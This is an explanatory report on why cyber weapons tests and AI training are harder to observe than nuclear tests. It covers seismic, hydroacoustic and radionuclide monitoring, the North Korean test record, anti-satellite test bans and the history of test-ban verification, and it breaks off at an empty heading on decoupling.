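# Why cyber weapons tests cannot be seen from outside, compared with nuclear tests and AI training

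## What a weapons test is and why it matters whether outsiders can see it

Testing a weapon means operating all or part of it to learn how it behaves or to show other people that it works. Nuclear tests are the best-known kind. NTI (2023), a nuclear security nonprofit, defines them as detonations of a nuclear device for experiment or demonstration, and counts about 2,087 by eight countries since 1945. States also test missiles, interceptors that destroy satellites, and programs that break into or damage computer systems.

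Whether outsiders can see a weapons test has affected what governments could agree on. A nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, air and water that distant instruments can record, which is largely why test bans became practical. Developers can test cyber weapons on closed networks, where outside instruments have nothing comparable to record. Training the most capable AI models takes very large computations, which may or may not leave traces that a foreign government could find and interpret.

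### What a test is for

Weapons designs need testing because predictions of how they will perform can be badly wrong. In early 1954 the United States exploded an experimental thermonuclear device, code-named Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its yield was equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, more than twice what was expected, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Fetter (1992) writes in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* that the United States and the Soviet Union have tested mainly to learn whether a design works, and that a new warhead takes at least half a dozen nuclear tests. He also thought that most of this work was avoidable, because nearly every US weapon system received a custom warhead when an existing one would have served. The US Defense Department's list of purposes for testing, which NTI reproduces, also includes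 measuring the effects of explosions and investigating safety problems in weapons already in service.

Tests also give the people responsible for the warheads confidence that they would work. This confidence can be too high or too low for the warheads' reliability, which Fetter uses to mean how well they would actually perform. Enough tests could measure reliability to any accuracy. Because deterrence depends on what leaders believe about each other's weapons, a loss of confidence could matter even if every warhead were sound. The US weapon laboratories argued at the time that they could not keep the stockpile reliable without testing, and pointed to past defects that tests had helped to correct. Fetter replied that a nuclear test had only once revealed a defect in a stockpiled weapon. In the other cases the testers were examining a problem they already suspected, and two thirds of all the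 problems were design errors found within four years of first production. The official US position came to resemble Fetter's. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that the United States has found no need for explosive tests to maintain its arsenal and relies on a yearly review of each weapon type.

States also test weapons to show that they have them. Fetter judges that every nuclear power except the United States carried out its first test as much to inform the world as to check its design. A test for show can be technically crude. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the US agency in charge of warheads has estimated that it could prepare a simple test for "political purposes" in six to ten months if the president suspended the usual regulations. A state that tests for show has no reason to hide. Monitoring matters when a state wants the knowledge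 from a test but would rather not be seen testing, and the prospect of being seen is enough to keep some states from testing at all. Fetter gives the example of Israel, for which an open test would have stimulated the nuclear ambitions of Arab states, brought on boycotts and put American aid at risk.

### Why agreements often limit tests instead of weapons

A weapons test happens at a particular time and place, while a stockpile can sit in a building for decades without outsiders recognizing it. Negotiators have made use of this difference since the 1950s. Fallout from the Bravo nuclear test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and made its crew ill, and soon afterwards India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" on nuclear explosions. He suggested that production and stockpiling could wait for a fuller settlement. Nehru was responding to the fallout and does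 not seem to have put explosions first because they were easier to check, but later negotiators found this order useful for verification too.

A long-range missile, for example, can carry several warheads, each inside its own reentry vehicle, the shell that protects it on its way down through the atmosphere. Outsiders cannot tell how many reentry vehicles a missile in a silo carries. The United States therefore argued that if one side had observed the other testing a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type should count as carrying the largest number seen (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Soviet negotiators eventually accepted this for SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, which never entered into force. The treaty defines launchers of multiple-warhead missiles as those of types "developed and tested" to launch such missiles (American Presidency Project,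 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*). START I, the arms reduction treaty of 1991, kept the principle for new types of missile, assigning each type the maximum number of reentry vehicles from its flight tests, according to the copy published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor.

Nobody could count the warheads inside missile silos, so negotiators counted what they had seen in flight instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* therefore slightly overstates a common contrast when it argues that states can count warheads but not virtual weapons, which a developer could regenerate without end. It is right about virtual weapons, but the harder problem with them may be that there is no visible event to count in place of the hidden stock.

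The choice between banning possession and banning tests is clearest for anti-satellite weapons. A ban on possession would need a definition of the weapon, but any satellite that can maneuver can also ram another one, and missile defense interceptors can reach most satellites in low orbits. Liemer and Chyba (2010), in *A Verifiable Limited Test Ban for Anti-satellite Weapons*, thought that a state might convert such interceptors into anti-satellite weapons by changing only their software, which no realistic inspection would catch. They proposed allowing possession but banning the deliberate destruction of objects in space above roughly 250 to 300 kilometers. Such destruction is hard to miss. When China destroyed its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C at an altitude of 864 kilometers in January 2007, the collision produced more than 2,300 pieces of trackable debris.

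Governments later moved some way in this direction. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles that climb directly from the Earth to a satellite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022) quotes the State Department as calling the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties". By October 2023, 37 states had made such a pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests* (2023).

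Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, was less sure about the "many parties". He found that only the United States runs a worldwide system for detecting missile launches, and that no state has a comprehensive picture of activity in orbit. His findings and the earlier claim could both be true, because a fair number of countries can see a cloud of debris, but far fewer could trace it to a launch or be sure they hadn't missed a test.

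Liemer and Chyba acknowledge that limiting tests leaves gaps. Their ban would not stop a state from stockpiling anti-satellite weapons without testing them. It would also permit tests below the altitude limit, and a state that can hit a satellite there would probably be confident that it could hit a slower one higher up, if its missile could reach that far.

### The vocabulary of monitoring

Verification is the process by which parties to an agreement monitor one another, analyze what they find, judge whether it amounts to compliance and handle any disputes. American officials did this when they estimated the size of a Soviet explosion and decided whether it had broken an agreed limit. The judgment is political as well as technical. The Office of Technology Assessment compared verification to enforcing a treaty that keeps each party on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must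 be to keep people off it depends on how deep the water is and what they could gain on the other bank. The ice gets thinner as monitoring improves, and the depth of the water represents the penalties for violators. Two governments that disagree about the gains from cheating will therefore disagree about whether the same treaty is verifiable, even if they accept the same measurements.

A signature is a physical or digital trace of an activity that someone outside the site can record, such as the debris from Fengyun-1C. The detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably detect. For the US network that tracks objects in space, Liemer and Chyba give a threshold of five to ten centimeters in low orbits and about a meter in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometers up. Identification means showing what kind of event caused a signal. A seismologist who has recorded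 a tremor still has to work out whether it came from an earthquake, a quarry blast or a bomb.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's permission. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recounts that the first American and Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arms relied largely on these means, in the form of satellite photographs. Cooperative monitoring covers inspections, declarations and instruments that work only because the host state allows them. In August 1987, under a 1986 agreement, American inspectors entered Soviet territory to examine a military exercise with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991) describes this as a breakthrough after decades of Soviet resistance to inspection on the ground. An activity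 with a strong signature can be monitored over a government's objections, but monitoring an activity without one requires the government's consent.

Detection thresholds also change over time. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium under an international authority from the mine onward, because its drafters saw no other way to catch a cheater. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018) uses this example to argue that people took several decades to develop ways of checking nuclear agreements, through better sensors and new organizations, and that the same might happen for cyber weapons. But better sensors help only if there is a signature to record, and the nuclear precedent cannot show that every technology has one.

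### Four questions to ask of a test

This report uses four questions to compare nuclear, cyber and AI development. No treaty or agency uses them as an official standard.

1. Does the developer need the test?
2. Does the test emit a signal that the developer cannot contain?
3. Does the signal show what the developer tested?
4. Does the signal arrive early enough to act on?

How much a developer needs a test depends on what it is trying to build. Fetter reported general agreement that a state could design and build a first-generation nuclear bomb, and have high confidence in it, without any nuclear explosion. Sweden reportedly produced such a design in a secret project in the 1950s. A state is more likely to test if it wants advanced weapons for fighting a war or has less technical expertise. It may also need a test to convince its own leaders. Fetter wondered whether Iraq's military leaders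 would have trusted their scientists' word that a primitive bomb would work, even if the scientists had been sure of it. A test ban therefore puts more pressure on some programs than on others, and perhaps least on a competent state that would be content with a simple weapon.

A developer can often make a weapons test harder to detect if it is willing to learn somewhat less from it, and only the final, full-scale trial may produce a signal that the developer cannot suppress. Analysts believe that China tested its satellite interceptor about once a year from 2004 to 2007, and only the last of these tests damaged a target. Liemer and Chyba write that the earlier flights may have been deliberate near misses or failures. Either way, they left no cloud of debris, although a country with good sensors could still track the launches.

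The purpose of an event can be in doubt even when the event is easy to detect. In February 2008 the United States shot down USA-193, one of its own satellites, which had failed and was about to fall to Earth. Nobody disputed what had happened or who had done it. American officials denied that it was an anti-satellite test, and the Russian defense ministry replied that the shootdown did not look as harmless as they claimed. Silverstein treats this as a general limit of verification tools, which can establish what happened but not why. Missile flight tests were more useful to treaty drafters because they revealed the number of reentry vehicles, which could be written into a treaty regardless of anyone's intentions.

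The usual standard for timing comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, who defined "effective verification" as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the violator its benefit. Watching for tests suits this standard fairly well because tests normally come before deployment. If a warhead needs half a dozen test explosions, rival states have several chances to notice before it enters service. They might have no such chance if a software change turns an interceptor into an anti-satellite weapon.

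### The cyber and AI counterparts

A cyber range is the closest equivalent to a nuclear test site for cyber weapons. It is a closed network that imitates real systems, such as a company's servers or the controls of a power station. People use it to practice and test attacks and defenses without affecting the real systems.

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Training creates the system rather than testing it, so it is closer to producing weapons-grade uranium or plutonium than to a nuclear test. Baker describes that production as the hardest step in making a bomb.

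A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The total number of FLOPs in a training run measures the run's size, however the developer spreads the work. For example, a thousand chips running for one month can reach the same total as a hundred identical chips running for ten months. Baker imagines an agreement that would require an independent safety auditor to approve any run above some high computing threshold in advance.

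A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a trained AI model can do, such as a scored series of break-in exercises on a cyber range. It can happen at a different time or place from the training. Another of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber capabilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. To check compliance, an outsider would have to know both that a training run was under way and what the evaluation had measured.

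## How a nuclear explosion is detected from far away

When a nuclear device explodes underground, it vaporizes the nearest rock and crushes or cracks the rock farther out. Beyond that, the shock weakens into elastic waves, which shake the ground without damaging it. Seismic stations can record these waves thousands of kilometers away. *Trends in Nuclear Explosion Monitoring Research & Development* (Maceira, Blom and colleagues, 2017) divides the science of monitoring into four parts: how the explosion generates a signal, how the signal travels, how sensors record it and how analysts process the recordings.

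The main international network for detecting nuclear explosions is the International Monitoring System (IMS), created under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's organization in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the network provisionally because the treaty has not yet entered into force.

### Compressional and shear waves

Two types of wave travel through the Earth's interior. In a compressional wave, or P wave, the rock moves back and forth along the direction of travel. In a shear wave, or S wave, the rock moves at right angles to that direction. P waves travel faster, so they reach a station before the S waves from the same event.

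An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which produces strong P waves. In perfectly uniform rock it would produce no shear waves, but real rock has layers and cracks and is already under stress, so real explosions produce some. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, which produces a lot of shear motion. Analysts therefore compare the strength of the two wave types. For the same seismic energy, an earthquake has much weaker P waves and much stronger shear waves than an explosion (Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov, 2021, *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation after the announced underground nuclear*).

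North Korea's test site allows an unusually clean comparison between nuclear explosions and small earthquake-like aftershocks. Both have occurred there within a few kilometers of each other, so their waves crossed nearly the same rock to reach the same stations. Kitov (2021), in *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests*, examined recordings from two stations a little over 400 kilometers away. Between three and six cycles per second, shear waves were almost absent from the recordings of the nuclear tests. In an aftershock on October 12, 2017, they were the largest part of the signal at every frequency he studied. The contrast was weaker at low frequencies, especially for the smaller tests, so the method works best at stations close enough to record the higher frequencies before the rock absorbs them.

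Analysts can also use surface waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, to tell explosions from earthquakes. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) compares an earthquake with an explosion whose short, rapid vibrations were about equally strong. The earthquake's surface waves were about ten times larger. Small explosions may not produce surface waves big enough to measure for this comparison. The explosion's depth and the release of existing stress in the rock also change the surface waves.

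### Finding the place

Each station records when the P wave arrives. The wave reaches nearby stations before distant ones, and a computer can use these differences to calculate where and when the event took place. At the CTBTO's International Data Centre in Vienna, software uses arrivals from different stations to list possible events, and analysts then check them.

The official bulletin includes an event only if at least three of the network's primary seismic stations recorded it. Kitov and colleagues explain that this rule comes from long experience with false events, which the software creates when it groups unrelated signals. Analysts reject about half of the weak candidates. The network's detection threshold therefore depends both on its instruments and on how many false alarms its staff can check. A looser rule would let in smaller explosions, but also many more mining blasts and false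 events caused by noise.

A single explosion can be hard to locate exactly. For North Korea's first test, the area of uncertainty covered 880 square kilometers. Analysts can locate an explosion much more precisely if they have a recording of an earlier one nearby, because a difference of a thousandth of a second in arrival time corresponds to only about eight meters on the ground. Kitov used this method to place all five North Korean tests from 2009 onward within a circle about two kilometers across.

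### Estimating the size

Seismologists measure the strength of P waves by body wave magnitude, or mb. An analyst divides the height of the largest swing in the first four seconds of the recording by the duration of one swing, then takes the logarithm. The analyst then corrects for the event's distance and depth, and averages the results from all the stations. One unit of magnitude corresponds to a tenfold difference in the size of the wave.

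Magnitude rises with yield, the energy of the explosion expressed as a weight of TNT. For a well-coupled explosion, meaning one in close contact with hard rock, the usual relation is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these coefficients for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45. For 500 tons, Y is 0.5 and its logarithm is about −0.30. Multiplying by 0.75 gives −0.23, and the magnitude is about 4.2. A tenfold increase in yield adds only 0.75 to the magnitude.

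The relation between magnitude and yield depends on the rock. At the Nevada Test Site in the western United States, the magnitude is 3.92 + 0.81 log10(Y), so a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.92. A magnitude of 4.45 would therefore indicate a yield of one kiloton at Semipalatinsk but about four and a half kilotons in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987) attribute the difference to geological variations in the crust and upper mantle.

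This difference caused suspicion before seismologists understood it. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan and told negotiators that the signal matched that of a five-kiloton explosion under the conditions of an American test in Nevada. Albert Latter, an American physicist who had helped develop the theory of decoupling, wrote that he did not accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet report understandable given what seismologists later learned about the two sites.

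Even the Semipalatinsk coefficients are not completely settled. In *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020) re-analyzed explosions in one part of the site and changed the constant slightly, to 4.55. Their summary prints the relation as 4.55 + log Y, without the 0.75 multiplier, which would give a 100-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 6.55. The omission may be a misprint, because Khalturin and colleagues found an upper limit of about 6.1 for an explosion of that size in hard rock.

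The formula also fails when the explosion couples poorly to the rock, as most mining blasts do. In the 1990s, industry set off a few hundred chemical explosions of more than a kiloton each year, and thousands of smaller ones. Some experts feared that these would swamp test-ban monitoring, but stations recorded roughly a hundred times fewer of them than the formula predicted. Miners usually fire many charges one after another, with short delays, so the waves do not add up as they would from a single blast. The resulting magnitude is typically 1.5 to 2 units lower than for a well-coupled explosion of the same size, which means waves 30 to 100 times smaller. Explosions under water or in waterlogged clay look larger than the same charge would in hard rock. A tester could deliberately weaken the signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling.

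### Explosions in the air, under water and in space

An explosion in the atmosphere puts little of its energy into the ground, but it produces a blast wave, an intense flash and radioactive debris. As the blast wave travels, it weakens into infrasound, which is too low for people to hear and can cross large distances. Infrasound stations detect it by measuring small changes in air pressure. Satellites can detect the flash, which has a distinctive double peak because the shock front briefly hides the hotter fireball inside it.

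Sound from an underwater explosion carries even better because the ocean contains a layer, the SOFAR channel, in which sound can travel thousands of kilometers with very little loss. According to CTBTO's *Technical description of the IMS Hydroacoustic Network* (2026), six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations in the IMS use underwater microphones, or hydrophones, at the end of cables. The other five use seismometers to record the waves that ocean sound produces when it strikes land. Near Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, three hydrophones hang about 1,200 meters below the surface in a triangle roughly two kilometers wide. Sound reaches them at slightly different times, which shows the direction it came from.

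Space has no rock, water or air to carry a shock, but satellites can directly detect the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion emits there. The IMS has no satellites, so monitoring space depends on the national technical means of the few countries that have suitable ones.

### Showing that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic waves can show that an event was an explosion, but not that it was nuclear. Khalturin and colleagues found no systematic difference between chemical and nuclear explosions in their maximum efficiency at producing seismic waves. A large enough charge of ordinary explosive, fired all at once in hard rock, would look much like a nuclear explosion on a seismogram. In practice, the size of an explosion often indicates whether it was nuclear, because well-contained single blasts of even one kiloton are very rare outside nuclear testing. When the researchers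 wrote, the United States had carried out only one comparable chemical explosion, in Nevada in 1993. The uncertainty matters most for small events, which could plausibly be chemical explosions.

Radionuclides, or radioactive atoms, can remove this doubt. A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium atoms into lighter ones, including radioactive forms of xenon, and no chemical explosive can do this. Xenon is especially useful because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything. Solid debris from an underground test mostly stays trapped in the rock, but xenon can seep out through cracks and drift away on the wind. Its radioactive forms decay at different rates, so analysts can use their proportions to help estimate when the atoms formed and whether they came from a bomb or a reactor.

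Radioactive xenon is imperfect evidence of a nuclear test. The gas may never leave the ground, or the wind may carry it away from every station. It decays within days or weeks, so a late leak may be too faint to measure. Nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), this background varies a lot around the world, and the organization has studied it since 2008, now with three mobile detectors in Japan.

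Analysts use wind models to calculate where the xenon could have come from before it reached the station that detected it. They then check whether a suspicious seismic event occurred there at a suitable time. The seismic data give the place and time of the event, and the xenon proves that a nuclear reaction occurred. With only the xenon, investigators may have a very large area to search.

### The International Monitoring System

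When complete, the IMS will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The numbers below combine planned totals from CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* with the system's status at the end of 2025.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | Waves through the ground |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | Waves through the ground, as extra data |
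| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the ocean |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | Very low sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases |
| Total | 321 | 293 | |

Forty of the radionuclide stations are also meant to have equipment that detects noble gases such as xenon. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had installed 32 of these systems and certified 26.

The seismic, sound and infrasound data travel to Vienna in near real time by satellite, cable and mobile links. When engineers repaired the hydrophones off Diego Garcia in June 2026, data began reaching Vienna within minutes, according to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*. The CTBTO then passes the raw data and its own analysis to the signatory states and leaves them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. Radionuclide evidence takes much longer because the wind has to carry the material to a station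 before anyone can collect and measure it.

The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, puts the network's detection threshold at 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb (*Less testing was a choice. So is the future*). Any threshold in tons is approximate, because seismic stations measure the size of the wave rather than the yield. By the two formulas above, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 in rock like Semipalatinsk's but only about 3.7 in Nevada. The threshold also depends on how close the nearest stations are and how noisy the ground around them is.

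These stations do not need to be in the country that carries out the test. The two closest to North Korea's test site are in Russia and South Korea. The stations need the cooperation of their host countries but not of North Korea, which has no practical way to stop the waves at its border.

### The six North Korean tests

North Korea conducted six announced tests between 2006 and 2017, and the IMS detected all of them. The magnitudes, station numbers and location areas in this table come from Kitov and colleagues. The yields are simple calculations from the Semipalatinsk and Nevada formulas, and they show how much the yield estimate depends on the assumed rock.

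| Date | mb | Stations used for mb | Area of uncertainty (km²) | Yield, Semipalatinsk formula (kt) | Yield, Nevada formula (kt) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 9, 2006 | 4.08 | 16 | 880 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| May 25, 2009 | 4.51 | 45 | 265 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.92 | 66 | 180 | 4.2 | 17 |
| January 6, 2016 | 4.81 | 63 | 193 | 3.0 | 13 |
| September 9, 2016 | 5.09 | 74 | 153 | 7.1 | 28 |
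| September 3, 2017 | 6.07 | 90 | 109 | 145 | 450 |

Published estimates generally put the 2006 test below one kiloton and the 2017 test between 100 and 250 kilotons, which is closer to the Semipalatinsk column. None of these yields is precise. Agencies calculate magnitude in slightly different ways, and with a slope of 0.75, an error of 0.2 in magnitude changes the yield by a factor of almost two. Depth also affects the yield estimate, and Kitov estimates that the last two tests took place between 1 and 1.5 kilometers down.

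The network can sometimes detect explosions below its stated threshold, as it did with the 2006 test. That test had a magnitude of 4.08, below the 4.2 that the Semipalatinsk formula gives for 500 tons, yet 16 stations recorded it well enough to measure its magnitude. Its surface waves were too weak to measure, so analysts could not compare them with its P waves. For the other five tests, surface wave magnitude was about 0.9 to 1.2 units lower than body wave magnitude, as expected for explosions.

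Radionuclide evidence is much patchier. About two weeks after the 2006 test, the IMS station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. Xenon did not reach the station at Takasaki in Japan until 55 days after the 2013 test, probably because it escaped from the tunnels late. South Korea reported traces of xenon after the 2017 test but could not tell from them what kind of device had exploded. Analysts could not clearly tie any xenon to the 2009 test or the two in 2016. North Korea had announced all six tests, so there was little doubt about them even when xenon was missing. Without xenon, it would be harder to contradict a government that denied a small test.

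Seismologists also had to identify the events that followed the last test. About eight and a half minutes after the explosion, stations recorded another event at the site with a magnitude of about 4.1, roughly the same as the 2006 test. Kitov interprets it as the collapse of the cavity that the bomb had left in the rock. Small aftershocks continued at the site for years, with more than 20 in the first nine months of 2021.

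Kitov and colleagues also searched older recordings for weak events that might have been hidden tests. They used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer slides a recording of a known event along other data, looking for the same pattern. This can detect signals that an analyst could not see in the background noise. They found several small events from 2014 and 2016 that closely resembled the later aftershocks. The researchers think these events came from collapsing cavities left by the tests of 2013 and January 2016. The technique depends on a good recording from the same place, so it would help less with a first test at an unknown site.

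### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Several recent improvements change how computers assemble events from signals. In 2025 a technical working group of the treaty's signatory states approved a program called NET-VISA as the new starting point for the analysts' review. It calculates which set of events most probably explains the signals across the whole network, rather than just grouping arrivals that fit together. Analysts still make the final decision. The CTBTO is also preparing software that compares new events with recordings of old ones, as Kitov and colleagues did for North Korea.

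The sensors have improved too. The CTBTO installed five new-generation noble gas systems in 2025. The repair off Diego Garcia restored hydrophones that had been out of service since their cable broke in 2014, and all 11 hydroacoustic stations were fully working for the first time. The 12-year gap shows that the network's coverage depends on money and maintenance as well as on physics.

Researchers are still refining the relation between magnitude and yield. Peacock (2026) fitted a new one to the Soviet Union's civilian nuclear explosions in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. She left out explosions in cavities and those that dug craters, so her relation applies only to confined explosions in solid rock. Correcting the positions of some explosions by up to 90 kilometers made no noticeable difference to their magnitudes.

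The United States has been setting off underground chemical explosions in Nevada to improve its detection methods. Because the experimenters know the exact size, place and time of each explosion, they can check whether their computer models predict the signals correctly. On October 18, 2023, they set off the first explosion in a series, equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, in a tunnel, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). This was about 3 percent of the stated IMS threshold. The team added small amounts of radioactive material, called radiotracers, to track how gas moves out of the rock. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2023), which also maintains the US warheads, said it would make the seismic data available to researchers worldwide.

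On September 30, 2026, the agency carried out another chemical explosion in the same tunnel complex. It recorded ground motion, infrasound, electromagnetic signals, tracer gases and the weather, and plans to use the data to test its models and refine its detection algorithms. The main aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions (NNSA, 2026). The United States says China conducted an explosion of this type at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but China calls the accusation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

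## How test bans were fitted to what could be detected, and what happens below that limit

The 1996 treaty bans even nuclear explosions that are far too weak for the IMS to identify, such as the one the United States accuses China of hiding in June 2020. Negotiators of earlier agreements mostly tried to set limits that they thought instruments could check.

### From the Geneva experts to the 1996 treaty

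In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to plan how to police a test ban. They recommended about 170 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, which they expected to recognize most underground explosions above roughly five kilotons. They also wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that nobody could identify from the recordings. Their consensus lasted only a few months, because new American tests that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than they had assumed, which meant that more earthquakes would resemble a test of a given size. Albert Latter and his colleagues then calculated that a tester could weaken the signal much further by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity.

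By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing mainly over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three, and Washington wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They also disagreed about how inspectors would work. According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Inspections also gave the visitors a chance to spy.

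A simple calculation suggests why seismologists could not have settled how many inspections were enough. If 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a hidden test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a state that tested repeatedly would risk discovery each time. But neither three nor seven inspections came close to guaranteeing discovery, and whether such odds would deter a government depends on how much it fears exposure.

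That August, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspections. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international physicians' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, attributes the ban to protests over the effects of testing on health and the environment. That explanation is hard to separate from one based on detection, because a well-contained underground test spreads little fallout and is also hard to identify. But concern about fallout would not explain why the negotiators spent so long on inspections.

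In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists could already detect explosions a hundred times smaller, so the remaining difficulty was measuring their size. By the formula for the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, a 150-kiloton explosion has a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who wrongly applied the formula for the American test site in Nevada to the same signal would get more than 450 kilotons, and could mistake a legal Soviet test for one more than three times the limit.

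*The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of posts from the American blog Arms Control Wonk, describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. By then each country had carried out about 300 more underground tests, according to *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign policy research institute.

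Seismologists from both blocs had meanwhile been working together, although there was no comprehensive test ban treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts, which began meeting in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades designing a worldwide seismic network and organizing trials in which countries exchanged recordings. Negotiators later built its ideas into the verification system of the 1996 treaty. Daley treats the group as evidence that joint technical testing can come before political agreement. The example is encouraging, but the scientists could not bring about the agreement themselves, and it came only after the Cold War ended.

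The Geneva negotiations ended in August 1996 without the required consensus because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10. This time the negotiators banned nuclear explosions of every size, although they knew that the planned monitoring network would miss very small ones. According to SWP, they did so because any minimum yield would have created a loophole. It would probably also have revived the old quarrels about how to measure an explosion.

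The treaty never defines a nuclear explosion. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that all the negotiating parties understood the term to mean an explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. But Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the parties never agreed on a definition. They regard "zero yield" as an interpretation championed by the United States, and as more of a political line than a technical one.

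Thirty years later, the treaty has not entered into force. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a guide to the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. But 44 particular states with nuclear weapons or the potential to make them must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and only 35 have. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the other nine. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

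Most of the treaty's verification measures for doubtful cases also can't be used until it enters into force. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) explains that states can't demand formal clarification from one another or request an on-site inspection before then. For now, inspectors can only practice. Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a simulated inspection in Namibia.

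### Adequate verification as a political judgment

Politicians usually ask whether a treaty's verification would be "adequate". Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that governments have to decide this themselves, because scientists can only estimate the remaining risk.

In the debate over decoupling, nobody doubted that a cavity could weaken a seismic signal, but how much a cheater could gain from this depended on the local geology, the quality of the digging and whether anything leaked out. Daley describes how opponents of a comprehensive ban chose the assumptions most favorable to the cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters, who could also cite sound physics, stressed how hard the work would be and what would happen to a government that got caught. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the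 treaty by 51 votes to 48. SWP lists doubts about verifying it in China and Russia among the reasons, along with concern about the reliability of American warheads.

Liang summarizes what the US National Academies concluded in 2012 about how much a state could learn from nuclear tests too small to be noticed. Explosions below 100 tons could help with safety tests and with simple, low-yield fission weapons that lack boosting, the use of a little fusion fuel to increase the fission yield. Between 100 tons and one kiloton, a state could also pursue better implosion designs and prove that a compact weapon works. Hidden tests could therefore be useful, especially to a state that wanted small battlefield weapons, but they would not provide a full-scale trial of a thermonuclear warhead. The detection network might be adequate for a government that worries mainly about new strategic weapons, but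 not for one that worries about battlefield weapons.

### How decoupling works

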